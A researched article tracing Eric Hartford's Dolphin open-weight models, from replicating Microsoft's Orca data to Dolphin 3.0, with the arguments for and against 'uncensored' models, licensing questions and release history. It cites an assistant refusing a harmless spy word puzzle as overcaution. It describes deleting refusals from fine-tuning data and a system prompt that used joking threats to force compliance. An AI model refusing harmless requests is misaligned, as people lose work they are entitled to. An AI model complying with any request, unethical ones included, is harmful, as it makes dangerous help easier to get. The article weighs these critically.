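# Eric Hartford's Dolphin models, from the Orca replication to Dolphin 3.0

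## How Dolphin began as an open version of Microsoft's Orca data

Dolphin is a series of open-weight language models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It began in July 2023 as an attempt to publicly recreate the training data behind Orca, a model Microsoft researchers had described in a paper that June. Dolphin's makers then removed the answers in which an AI declines a request, so that whoever runs a Dolphin model sets its rules. Eric Hartford, who started the series, had worked as a software engineer for 25 years, as he recounts in *The With Programming Language* (Hartford, 2026). He also founded Cognitive Computations, the group that published the early models and is now called Quixi AI.

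### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks a base model a question, it may produce more questions, since a list of questions is plausible text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples form an instruction dataset, in which each request is paired with an answer. As Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Flan Collection*, a model trained on many tasks written as instructions also gets better at following instructions for tasks it was not trained on. Many assistants also take a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that sets the assistant's role and rules.

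Writing thousands of good answers by hand is slow, so in early 2023 many makers of open assistants collected them from ChatGPT. In his May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explained that some of these answers were refusals, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests. A model trained on them learns when to refuse and how to word it, in the same way it learns to summarise an article, even if its developers never decided that it should refuse anything. Hartford calls the values and limits passed on this way "alignment", a narrower sense than the word generally has in AI research.

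His example comes from the instruction dataset of WizardLM, an open assistant of the time. The request is a word puzzle in which the model plays a spy and hides a short message in a list of quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical. The puzzle is harmless, but a model trained on this pair learns to refuse similar ones.

Hartford responded by finding and deleting as many refusals and biased answers as he could, then fine-tuning on what remained, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Other people had already done this for Vicuna, another assistant with ChatGPT's answers in its training data, and he adapted their work to WizardLM's roughly 70,000 examples. He published WizardLM variants with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, the smallest of which took about 26 hours to train on four data-centre graphics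 processors. He also published a 13-billion-parameter variant of a hybrid, Wizard-Vicuna. Because the procedure barely changed, most of the difference in behaviour between a variant and its original should come from the missing examples.

He called these variants "uncensored". The term describes how the training data was prepared and does not guarantee that the model will answer everything, because deleting "as many" refusals as possible can still leave some in the data.

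### The announcement of 2 July 2023

The WizardLM and Vicuna variants all depended on instruction datasets that other people had made public. Orca looked better than any of them, and Hartford doubted that Microsoft would ever release its data.

Microsoft Research's *Orca* (2023) page calls the method explanation tuning. A small model learns to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. A system prompt instructs the larger model to explain how it reaches an answer, and the small model trains on both the explanation and the answer. Microsoft reported that Orca outperformed the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna by more than 100% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 42% on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams.

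The announcement, Hartford's *Dolphin* (2023), went up on 2 July. Microsoft would probably release the model, Hartford reasoned there, but "might not release the dataset", and so he resolved to "duplicate their efforts". Having the data mattered more to him than having one more model, because a dataset can go into any base model, at any size. The announcement lists six candidates:

- LLaMA, from Meta, with 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters
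- XGen, from Salesforce, with 7 billion
- MPT, from MosaicML, with 30 billion
- Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, with 40 billion

The data was ready on that day; the models were still in progress.

Hartford credited a group of volunteers, including Wing "Caseus" Lian and NanoBit of the OpenAccess AI collective. Rohan, Teknium and Pankaj Mathur also worked on the project, and Tom "TheBloke" Jobbins compressed models so that they would run on ordinary computers. The company chirper.ai gave money. Hartford had first presented the project as OpenOrca, and several of the same people used that name for a sister dataset. The documentation for that dataset describes in detail where the copying went wrong.

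### Building the dataset

The requests came from FLANv2, a public collection from Google. Longpre and colleagues built it by merging earlier collections of language tasks and adding material for reasoning, dialogue and programming. It has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Much of it is standard research exercises, such as answering a question about a passage, turned into instructions with templates. FLANv2 includes an answer to each request, which the Orca method replaces with one from a stronger model.

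According to OpenOrca's card on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models and datasets, each record holds a system prompt, a question from FLAN, and the response that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 returned when the makers submitted the two together. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's stronger and more expensive model. Dolphin's makers gathered about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and, after removing duplicates, about 3.5 million from GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 supplied about 22% of the answers.

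Hartford's team followed the Orca paper in how much they drew from each part of FLAN and how often they used each system prompt. They deliberately departed from it in one way, by putting all of FLAN's roughly 75,000 chain-of-thought items, which work through a problem in steps, into the GPT-4 portion instead of taking a sample. There was some reason to think this would help. When Longpre and colleagues left chain-of-thought data out of the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, its average score on step-by-step reasoning tasks fell from 35.8 to 28.8.

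Hartford's team then filtered the data to remove what the announcement lists as "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias". They wanted a model without limits of its own, to which each user could add a "personalized alignment LoRA". A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that a user trains separately and attaches to a finished model, so different users could in principle give the same Dolphin model different rules.

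The card of the first trained model, also headed *Dolphin* and written by Hartford, gives exact counts for the cleaned data.

| Stage | GPT-4 answers | GPT-3.5 answers | GPT-4 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | about 1,000,000 | about 3,500,000 | 22% |
| After filtering, further removal of duplicates, and cleaning | 842,610 | 2,625,353 | 24% |

About a million records were lost between the two rows, roughly 16% of the GPT-4 answers and 25% of the GPT-3.5 answers. Hartford does not break the loss down by cause. Filtering and cleaning probably account for most of it, because the later round of duplicate removal shrank the files in Cognitive Computations' *dolphin* repository by only about 5%. The cut is surprisingly large for a collection built mainly from research exercises, but it does not show how many answers were refusals, because the filter had other targets too and the starting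 figures are round numbers.

Bias is the hardest of those targets to identify. Refusals tend to use stock wording, and a reader commenting on *Uncensored Models* said they should be fairly easy to spot. But the reader asked how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether removing them would just push the model towards the filterer's own bias. The objection is fair, since Hartford saw a "liberal and progressive political bias" in ChatGPT and someone with other politics would have flagged different answers. Deleting a biased answer also doesn't show the model what a balanced one looks like.

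### How close the copy came to Orca

The filtering was a deliberate departure from Orca. Other differences arose because the publicly available data did not quite match the Orca paper's description. According to the OpenOrca card, the paper reports 150,000 chain-of-thought items, twice as many as FLAN contains, and the OpenOrca team suspected that the paper had omitted or misdescribed something. The team had also used ready-made copies of FLAN from Hugging Face, which were missing about 1.25 million items in one part and 200,000 in another. Altogether, OpenOrca was about 1.5 million items smaller than Microsoft's original dataset.

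Dolphin has a gap of similar size. Its larger file is named "flan5m", apparently after the 5 million GPT-3.5 answers in Orca, but the announced figure was 3.5 million. Hartford attributed the difference to duplicates. Both explanations could be true, given how much the two projects shared.

Even a perfect copy of the recipe would have produced different data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not return the same text each time. Hartford's team collected new answers to the questions, and the small model learns from those answers. The result then depends on the base model, the order of training, the number of passes through the data, and the balance between sources. Longpre and colleagues found that without their balancing of sources, the same 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 50.3 to 45.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects.

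For the first Dolphin model, Hartford's team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the GPT-3.5 answers for three passes, then on the GPT-4 answers for two and a half passes at half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). The team stopped each stage when it feared the model would start memorising its examples. Training took about 600 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Hartford was editing the model's page, Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-llama-13b* (2023), on 23 July, three weeks after the announcement. The scores on that page come from a public leaderboard that did not include BIG-Bench Hard or AGIEval, the two tests on which Microsoft had based its claims, so they do not measure how much of Orca's gain Dolphin recovered.

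The sister project did run those tests. Lian, Goodson and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOrca_Preview1*, fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on 200,000 selected GPT-4 answers, less than 6% of their data, for less than $200. Their model achieved about 60% of the improvement over Vicuna that Microsoft had reported. They too had removed answers in which the model talks about being an AI, but they did so because they believed such text harms reasoning. The team reported that a later OpenOrca model, made with the OpenChat project, beat Orca's published scores. Neither test measured Dolphin itself, but the results suggest that data of this kind could provide much of Orca's benefit, and that the outcome depended considerably on data selection and training.

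### Licences and OpenAI's terms

Hartford published the dataset under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Each Dolphin model, however, is built on someone else's base model and falls under that model's licence. The first used the original LLaMA, which Meta had released for non-commercial use only, so companies had no right to sell services based on that Dolphin model.

The answers also raise a licensing problem because they came from OpenAI's models. The 14 March 2023 version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* prohibited customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It transferred OpenAI's rights in the output to the customer, but "subject to your compliance" with the rest of the terms. If making Dolphin broke the rule on competing models, OpenAI could argue that the transfer never took effect and that Hartford had no rights in the answers to license.

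Another developer, BramVanroy (2024), described in *New license for datasets* how he or she had struggled for months with the same clause, unsure what counts as competing, whether the clause binds third parties, and whether it is even legal. Out of caution, BramVanroy had used only non-commercial licences before switching to Apache 2.0.

On 1 November 2024, after OpenAI had updated its terms, Hartford (2024) set out his own answer in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*. He argues that terms of use are a contract and bind only the people who agree to them. The user who generates the data must obey the clause, but can release the data under an open licence. Later recipients can then train whatever they like on it, because the clause does not bind them. On this reading, someone who downloads Dolphin's dataset is safe, but there is much less protection for people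 who generated the answers and then trained models on them, as Hartford's own team did.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, agree that contracts do not bind third parties such as later recipients of the data, and they think a claim against the first user is possible but far from certain. They also doubt that the clause is enforceable at all. In many American courts, federal copyright law overrides a contract that tries to create copyright-like control over material nobody owns, and a language model's output mostly cannot be copyrighted. That would weaken OpenAI's claim to have kept any rights in Dolphin's answers, and would leave little in those answers for the Apache licence to cover. The question was untested when they wrote, because AI companies had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce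 such terms.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, still forbid using output to develop competing models. However, the sentence that assigns the output to the user no longer makes that assignment conditional on compliance. The *Services Agreement* for business customers has a similar ban, "except for a Permitted Exception".

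## Why Hartford wanted users to set the rules

Hartford made his case for letting users set the rules seven weeks before he announced Dolphin, in a May 2023 post explaining how he had filtered WizardLM's data. For general purposes, he found OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good", and he thought popular public chatbots were right to resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. Alignment also gives a chatbot's company some legal and political protection. But he objected that open models had picked up the same limits from ChatGPT's answers, and that the people running those models had no say in the limits.

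He gave four reasons for making models without those limits: people hold different values, refusals block legitimate uses, a computer should obey its owner, and people who want to choose a model's rules need a neutral model to start from. Two days later, Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, which contained a reply he had requested from GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be more civil than his human critics. He then had it answer its own rebuttal. He saw some validity on both sides but judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4 wrote for whichever side he asked it to, so the exchange is not evidence of who is right, but it contains most of the important objections.

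### One company's values

Hartford's cultural argument was that ChatGPT's answers reflect American popular culture and law, while other countries, and factions within the United States, have different values. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model that suits them. He denied that there is one correct alignment and said that even if there were, nobody had shown that it should be OpenAI's.

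A reader can accept this without sharing his view that ChatGPT leans left. People disagree, often reasonably, about many of the questions they ask an assistant, and a developer who copies ChatGPT's answers also copies OpenAI's positions on those questions. Closed systems also have critics whose politics are quite different from Hartford's. Abeba Birhane, who studies racial and sexist bias in AI datasets, told the technology site 404 Media that outsiders can at least examine a bad open dataset but can barely judge what OpenAI uses. Her remarks appear in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, an article about the venture capital firm that gave Hartford a grant for Dolphin.

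One objection in GPT-4's rebuttal is that a hate group is also an interest group. The counter-rebuttal is that law enforcement should deal with extremists, because limits on the tool could also suppress lawful but controversial speech. That answer is reasonable for crimes the police can trace, but less convincing for propaganda, much of which is legal. The First Amendment Coalition's summary of a July 2023 New York Times report includes a warning from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science. He thought it would be easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story in endless variations that sound like real people.

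Differences in values are a good reason to let people adjust a model's answers on contested questions, but a much weaker reason to remove refusals on every subject. Groups that disagree bitterly about abortion mostly agree that a model shouldn't help someone build a bomb.

### Legitimate requests

Fiction is Hartford's best example of a use that refusals block. Stories like *Game of Thrones* are full of murderers and torturers, but many assistants of the time would not help write such scenes. He also defended erotic roleplay, which is legal whether or not others approve of it. Refusing in these cases prevents little harm and hinders someone who has done nothing wrong.

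He extended the point to curiosity. He wrote that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one, and that the knowledge itself is not illegal. This is harder to defend, because the model has only the text of the request, so a curious teenager and someone planning an attack who type the same sentence will get the same answer. Most people who ask are probably harmless, but whoever sets the model's limits is choosing a response for all of them.

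GPT-4's rebuttal lists misinformation, harassment and incitement to violence among the likely misuses. The reply compares AI to the internet, which also enables abuse. According to the reply, society should educate users and punish those who do harm, and leave the technology alone. But punishment requires someone to notice the harm and find the person responsible, and a model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider.

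Another objection in the rebuttal is that a model that always complies can still be wrong, and a confident wrong answer may be worse than a refusal. The counter-rebuttal's response, that accuracy is often subjective, is poor because it may hold for political judgements but doesn't hold for drug doses. Hartford could have made the stronger argument that deleting refusals does not in itself teach a model anything false. The risk comes from removing "avoidance" as well, as Dolphin's makers did, because some evasive answers may have been honest admissions that ChatGPT didn't know.

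### Whose computer it is

Hartford's third argument is about ownership. He argued that his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so an AI on his own computer shouldn't decide whether to answer him. The argument is stronger than these comparisons suggest. A company that runs a chatbot on its own machines can reasonably set conditions for using it, but once someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, the company no longer provides a service, and its limits still override the owner's wishes.

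According to GPT-4's rebuttal, the analogy fails because AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society and so needs some form of accountability. The counter-rebuttal is that people can misuse cars too, but society lets them drive and holds those who break the rules responsible. Cars are an awkward choice for Hartford's side because drivers need licences and manufacturers have to fit brakes and seat belts that meet a standard, all before anyone has caused an accident. The toaster analogy also leaves out that AI can teach people to do new things. Libraries do this too, and few people would want them to keep books from certain readers.

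Hartford also defended his models by telling 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model." By this reasoning, removing refusals adds no dangerous knowledge. That is true, but a base model is awkward to get answers from until someone fine-tunes it. An uncensored assistant therefore makes information easier to get, even if it contains nothing that the base model lacked.

How much an uncensored model matters depends on what people could do without it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. They note that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them away, but they expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do so. A determined attacker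 would therefore not have needed Hartford, but a ready-made uncensored model saves those other users the work.

Dolphin's marginal risk was probably small when it first appeared, because uncensored versions of Vicuna and WizardLM already existed. But Hartford had made several of those himself, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. If each developer compares a new model only with those already available, no one measures the total increase.

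If the dangerous knowledge is in base models from the start, the companies that train them are in the best position to keep it out, though Hartford did not draw this conclusion. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add afterwards, although it may remove some of the model's useful abilities.

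### A compliant model with rules on top

The last of the four arguments is technical and explains Dolphin's design. Hartford wanted what he called composable alignment, in which people assemble the values they want from separate parts. The lower layer is an instruction model that follows requests and has as few limits of its own as possible. The operator (whoever runs the model, for themselves or for others) adds the rules as a second layer.

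Hartford told 404 Media that he did not oppose alignment. He thought it belonged with service providers, "not baked into the instruction model", so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood and Disney could each have their own AI. The advantage is clearest for organisations that work on subjects a cautious model avoids. A sexual health charity can tell a model without built-in refusals what to leave out, but it will struggle to get useful advice from one trained to decline questions about sex.

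This version of Hartford's argument instead gives control to whoever runs the model, who is only sometimes the person typing. People who run it on their own computers set their own rules. Someone who talks to Disney's assistant gets Disney's rules, which may be stricter than OpenAI's.

For the second layer, the Dolphin announcement proposed a personal LoRA for each user. For the later Dolphin 3.0, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury recommend the system prompt, where the operator can set a character, a mood or rules (*Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*). In their example, a programming assistant must answer in Go even when the user asks for Python, so the operator's rule takes priority over the user's request. They say only that Dolphin will "try its best" to follow such rules. If a model readily does what people ask, users may also find it easy to talk it out of its instructions.

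By October 2025 Hartford was recommending a sturdier safeguard, a guard model, which is a second model that classifies and filters both requests and responses. Because it checks the conversation from outside the main model, it can stop a bad answer that the main model has already produced. Hartford made the recommendation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an angry reply to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which the US standards agency NIST criticised the security of the Chinese company's models. He attributed the agency's findings to politics but accepted that it is a legitimate concern when users can get a model to bypass its safeguards. He also advised developers of production applications to test any model they use and not to rely only on the limits trained into it.

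Hartford also built a model with firm limits he chose himself. Samantha, a companion he released later in May 2023, was supposed to refuse illegal requests, romance and sexual roleplay. In *Meet Samantha* he asked people not to request an uncensored version. Samantha supports his statement that he was not against alignment, but it undermines his claim that without an unaligned instruction model "we have nothing to build alignment on top of". He fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model, on about 6,000 conversations from GPT-4 that already reflected Samantha's limits, rather than starting from an uncensored assistant.

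The neutral layer is still convenient. Generating Samantha's conversations took six days and cost $1,000, and Hartford found the companion's answers "a bit robotic and stiff". An organisation that wanted a general assistant would need a far broader dataset. With Dolphin, it would only have to write the rules. This is a good practical reason for the design, but not the necessity that Hartford presented.

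### The argument for businesses

The Dolphin 3.0 card makes the same case in commercial terms. Christians, Republicans and novelists have gone, and the reader is now a company that wants to put AI into its products. Hartford and colleagues list four problems with the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- The provider controls the system prompt, and its changes can break a customer's software.
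- It controls the versions, and may alter a model silently or retire one that a business depends on.
- It applies the same alignment to every customer, whatever the application.
- It sees every query and could use that data in ways the customer would not want.

A business can have these ordinary concerns about depending on a supplier without having any opinion about censorship. But any open-weight model addresses three of the four equally well. A company that downloads Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 also gets a model that won't change, control of the system prompt, and queries that stay on its own machines. Only the complaint about alignment is a reason to choose Dolphin in particular, and it matters mostly to businesses whose customers run into refusals.

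Bengio and colleagues agree with much of the general case. Open weights let organisations with less money adapt a model to a minority language or to jobs such as legal drafting and medical note-taking. They also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own devices. But a business that keeps the same version for years also keeps its flaws, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

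### Private users

The two-layer design depends on somebody adding the second layer. Hartford advises this on the cards for the early models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 version. On the Dolphin 2.1 card, he warns that the model will comply with any request, "even unethical ones", and tells readers to add their own alignment layer "before exposing the model as a service". The advice is sensible for a company, which could lose customers or be sued, but Dolphin 2.1's Apache 2.0 licence does not require anyone to add safeguards.

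The model cards do not recommend a second layer for someone using Dolphin alone at home, which follows from the argument about ownership. Hartford wanted private users to be free to choose whether to add restrictions, and most people who download an uncensored model presumably choose not to. The private user therefore often has only the compliant lower layer.

That relies heavily on the difference between a public chatbot, which Hartford agreed should resist dangerous questions, and a private copy, which he thought should answer them. A public service does reach far more people, including children, and its operator is answerable for what it provides. But Hartford made this concession partly because public chatbots are easy to access, and downloadable models now are too. The Dolphin 3.0 card gives a single command that downloads and starts the model. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are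 free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says that anyone can now run a state-of-the-art model for "great things and terrible things". As this gets easier, it becomes harder to explain why a public chatbot should refuse a question that a private copy will answer.

Hartford holds users personally responsible for what they do with the models. He ends the 2023 post by comparing the model to a knife, a car or a lighter, and the Dolphin 3.0 card adds guns, fire and the internet. In a note on Dolphin 2.6, he calls the user the "sole author" of whatever the model generates. This moral position is consistent with the rest of his argument, but a developer cannot settle legal responsibility by declaring it on a web page. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful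 purposes, and they point out that a release is irreversible. Hugging Face could take a Dolphin model down, which would stop many casual users from finding it, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

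## The releases from Llama 2 to Dolphin 3.0

Between July 2023 and February 2025, Hartford and a changing group of collaborators released versions of Dolphin built on more than a dozen base models. They always aimed for an assistant that does what it is told, but by the end they had replaced most of the original training data.

| Version | Date | Base model | Main data change | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
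| First model | 23 July 2023 | LLaMA 13B | Orca-style data only | Non-commercial |
| Llama 2 version | 6 August 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Orca-style data only | Llama 2 |
| 2.0 | 2 October 2023 | Mistral 7B | Airoboros added | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 11 October 2023 | Mistral 7B | No clear change | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 29 October 2023 | Mistral 7B | Samantha and WizardLM added | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 14 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Coding data added, Samantha and WizardLM removed | Apache 2.0 |
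| 2.6 | 28 December 2023 | Mistral 7B | Samantha restored | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.8 | 31 March 2024 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | No change listed | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.9 | Spring 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Tool-use data added | Llama 3 |
| 2.9.1 | 10 May 2024 | Llama 3 8B | SystemChat and UltraChat removed | Llama 3 |
| 2.9.2 | Mid-2024 | Qwen2 72B | SystemChat restored | Tongyi Qianwen |
| 2.9.3 | July 2024 or later | Mistral Nemo 12B | Multilingual SystemChat added | Apache 2.0 |
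| 3.0 | Early 2025 | Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | New mixture of public datasets | Depends on base model |

Upload histories on Hugging Face confirm the table's dates for the first model, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6. The dates for 2.0, 2.2 and 2.8 come from a version table kept by Ollama, a program for running models at home. Those for the Llama 2 version and 2.9.1 come from Featherless, a company that hosts open models, and may be a little early. Featherless' *dphn/dolphin-llama-13b* (2023) gives 2 July for the first model, but the upload history from Cognitive Computations shows that Hartford only created the repository that day and added the weights three weeks later. The cards for 2.9, 2.9.2, 2.9.3 and 3.0 have no exact date, so their dates in the table are estimates based on the age of the base models and other components.

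### The first models and the a16z grant

Two weeks after the first model, Hartford moved to Llama 2, which Meta had licensed for commercial use by most companies. Featherless' *dphn/dolphin-llama2-7b* (2023) dates the 7-billion-parameter version to 6 August.

On 30 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, announced grants for open-source AI developers and said it would take no stake in what they built. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among projects that advance the field. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes an AI newsletter, covered the grants under the heading "AI culture war++" and counted eight recipients. One was fine-tuning uncensored models, while others were compressing models to run locally or building a web interface for them. Jobbins, who compressed many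 Dolphin models, also had a grant. The programme therefore funded both Dolphin and some of the tools that made it easy to run at home.

Hartford told 404 Media that a16z paid for the computing he needed to finish Dolphin and had no control over the project. Its one condition was that it could decide whether he thanked it in the model card and release announcement. It also planned a dinner where grant recipients could meet, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas. The firm did not disclose how much it gave. The support probably began before the grant was publicly announced, because the first Dolphin model had been out for five weeks by then, and Hartford and colleagues later credited the grant with making "Dolphin 1.0" possible. The money also helped Hartford set up a lab at home.

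### The Mistral 7B versions

In October 2023 Hartford switched to Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral 7B was released under the Apache 2.0 license, so Dolphin no longer carried Meta's conditions. The *Dolphin 2.0* model card credits a16z with sponsoring the training. Hartford added Airoboros, a dataset by Jon Durbin, to make the model more creative, a sensible addition to data built mostly from research exercises. Ollama's table places this change in version 2.1, but the 2.0 card already lists Airoboros.

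The 2.0 card also introduced ChatML, a format that uses markers to separate the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer. The first model had used a format similar to Vicuna's, but Hartford said he would use ChatML for all future releases. Dolphin's operators are supposed to set its rules, and a consistent format lets software put those rules in the same place every time.

Training took 48 hours on four A100s, an Nvidia chip older than the H100, and made ten passes through the data. That is 192 processor-hours, against about 4,800 for the first model, which made only two and a half to three passes. Mistral 7B is about half the size of the first model's base, which explains only part of the difference. Hartford almost certainly used only a small part of the original 3.5 million examples, though the exact amount is not on the model card.

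Version 2.2 followed on 29 October, with new data for conversation and empathy. According to Hartford's card for a larger 2.2 model, reproduced in TheBloke's *dolphin-2.2-70B-GGUF*, he added examples from WizardLM and from Samantha, an AI companion he had built to have firm limits. He left out the parts about Samantha's identity and relationships, and meant the rest to help with long conversations and personal advice. Version 2.2.1 came out a day later, and Ollama's *dolphin-mistral:7b-v2-q4_1* describes it as a checkpoint release to fix overfitting. Hartford had apparently trained 2.2 for too long and went back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from before the model began memorising its examples.

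Hartford built the 70-billion-parameter model from StellarBright, a version of Llama 2, and trained it for five days on four A100s. He could train such a large model on so few chips because he used qLoRA, which trains a LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. He also made a version from Yi, a 34-billion-parameter Chinese model. dphn's *Dolphin 2.2* card for it again credits a16z, but the model is under Yi's licence.

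### Dolphin 2.5 and the race to use Mixtral

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on Friday 8 December 2023. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text it generates. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford calls the release "a grand puzzle". Volunteers had to work out how to run the model and then fine-tune it before Mistral published an official version for the usual software.

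To start quickly on Mixtral, Hartford cancelled the training of a 33-billion-parameter coding model, which freed up his processors, and began on Saturday 9 December. Axolotl, his fine-tuning software, did not support Mixtral yet. When its developers added support for an unofficial conversion of the model, he had to restart. Mistral's official version appeared on Monday 11 December and required more changes to Axolotl, so he restarted again.

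Hartford published Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b on 14 December, six days after Mixtral appeared (upload history, Cognitive Computations, *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b*, 2023). Training took three days on four A100s and made one and a half passes through the data (Cognitive Computations, *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b*). Convai, a company that makes AI characters, had replaced a16z as the sponsor.

The biggest change to the data was in programming. Hartford had written a new coding dataset for the model he cancelled, and he used it here along with two Magicoder datasets of about 75,000 and 110,000 examples. He removed Samantha and WizardLM without explaining why, and added three other community datasets, Synthia, OpenHermes and Pure-Dove, to improve conversation. The original Dolphin data was now one of eight datasets listed on the card.

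Hartford filtered out refusals as before. He had also planned to make Dolphin "super uncensored" through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a further stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but he found it compliant enough without this. Instead he wrote a system prompt that used joking promises and threats to push the model to comply. The prompt worked, but the model sometimes brought the jokes into its answers. Hartford said his data for Dolphin 3.0 should make the role of system prompts clearer.

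A reader commented on Hartford's post that Dolphin had still refused a test question about a crime. Hartford replied that he had trained it with no refusals in the dataset, but that the base model "still has it's opinions" and the reader needed to use a system prompt. His original method, filtering refusals out of the fine-tuning data, doesn't remove refusals the model has already learned. Base models can learn some from ordinary web text, which by late 2023 included many of ChatGPT's answers.

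Hartford restored the Samantha empathy data in version 2.6 "due to popular demand", as he wrote in Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral 8x7b*, and replaced Synthia and Pure-Dove with a dataset called Capybara. He also fixed a mistake in the training configuration and said the fix improved the quality "a lot". Because he changed the data and the configuration together, comparing 2.5 with 2.6 cannot isolate Samantha's effect.

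Ollama dates the Mistral 7B version of 2.6 to 27 December, while the upload history in Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.6-mistral-7b* (2023) shows Hartford working on it on the 28th. In *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, Hartford and Fernandes made the same changes to a version built on a small Microsoft model with an MIT licence, which is also permissive. In March 2024, version 2.8 moved the 7-billion-parameter line to Mistral's updated base, which can process about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

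### Function calling and the repairs to 2.9

Hartford, Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes built Dolphin 2.9 on Meta's Llama 3. It was the first version advertised as supporting function calling, in which a model writes a request for another program, such as a search engine or a calculator, the surrounding software runs that program, and the model uses the result. The model has to learn when to make a request and how to write it so the software can read it.

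The training configuration in Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* lists 15 data files. Five contain examples of using tools or acting as an agent, four contain programming, and others cover mathematics, general conversation and system prompts. Only one has the original Dolphin name. The Samantha file is labeled "not_samantha_norefusals", which suggests that the team had removed both Samantha's identity and the limits Hartford gave her.

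This time the team updated all of the model's weights, which took two and a half days on eight Nvidia L40S processors from Crusoe Cloud. Judging by the training log, the last of the three passes through the data may have been one too many. The loss, a measure of the model's error, kept falling on the training examples, but on examples kept out of training it reached its lowest point, 0.617, near the end of the second pass and rose to about 0.66 in the third. That usually means a model has begun to memorise its training data. But the team had kept back only 0.02% of the data, and the loss does not directly measure the quality of the answers.

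The more obvious fault was that Dolphin 2.9 talked too much about its "SYSTEM MESSAGE". A bug in SystemConversations, one of the new datasets, caused this. Hartford had wanted better data of this kind, on system prompts, partly because Dolphin 2.5 had a similar problem and kept mentioning what was in its system prompt. The model card's suggested stopgap was to add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to discuss it.

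For 2.9.1 the team retrained the model without SystemChat, apparently another name for the same dataset, and without UltraChat, a large collection of conversations. Featherless' *dphn/dolphin-2.9.1-llama-3-8b* (2024) says the retraining was meant to improve the model's reliance on its system prompt and the length of its answers. Since the team removed both datasets at once, it is hard to tell which of them affected answer length.

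The next version used SystemChat again but not UltraChat. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B* used a much larger base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained only the weights chosen by a tool called Laser Scanner, which picked 36 of the model's 80 layers for each main type of weight. Crusoe again provided the processors, this time eight H100s. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen licence applied to the finished model.

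Hartford and Cognitive Computations then trained Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b on a filtered SystemChat and a separate multilingual version of it. The training data still included one file of original Dolphin data. The model's base dates from July 2024 and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

### Dolphin 3.0

Hartford said in December 2023 that he was working on the data for Dolphin 3.0, and it took him about another year to finish. The first 3.0 models came out no earlier than late December 2024, because one of the models his team used to prepare the data was released by DeepSeek at that time. OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, lists a reasoning version from 13 February 2025.

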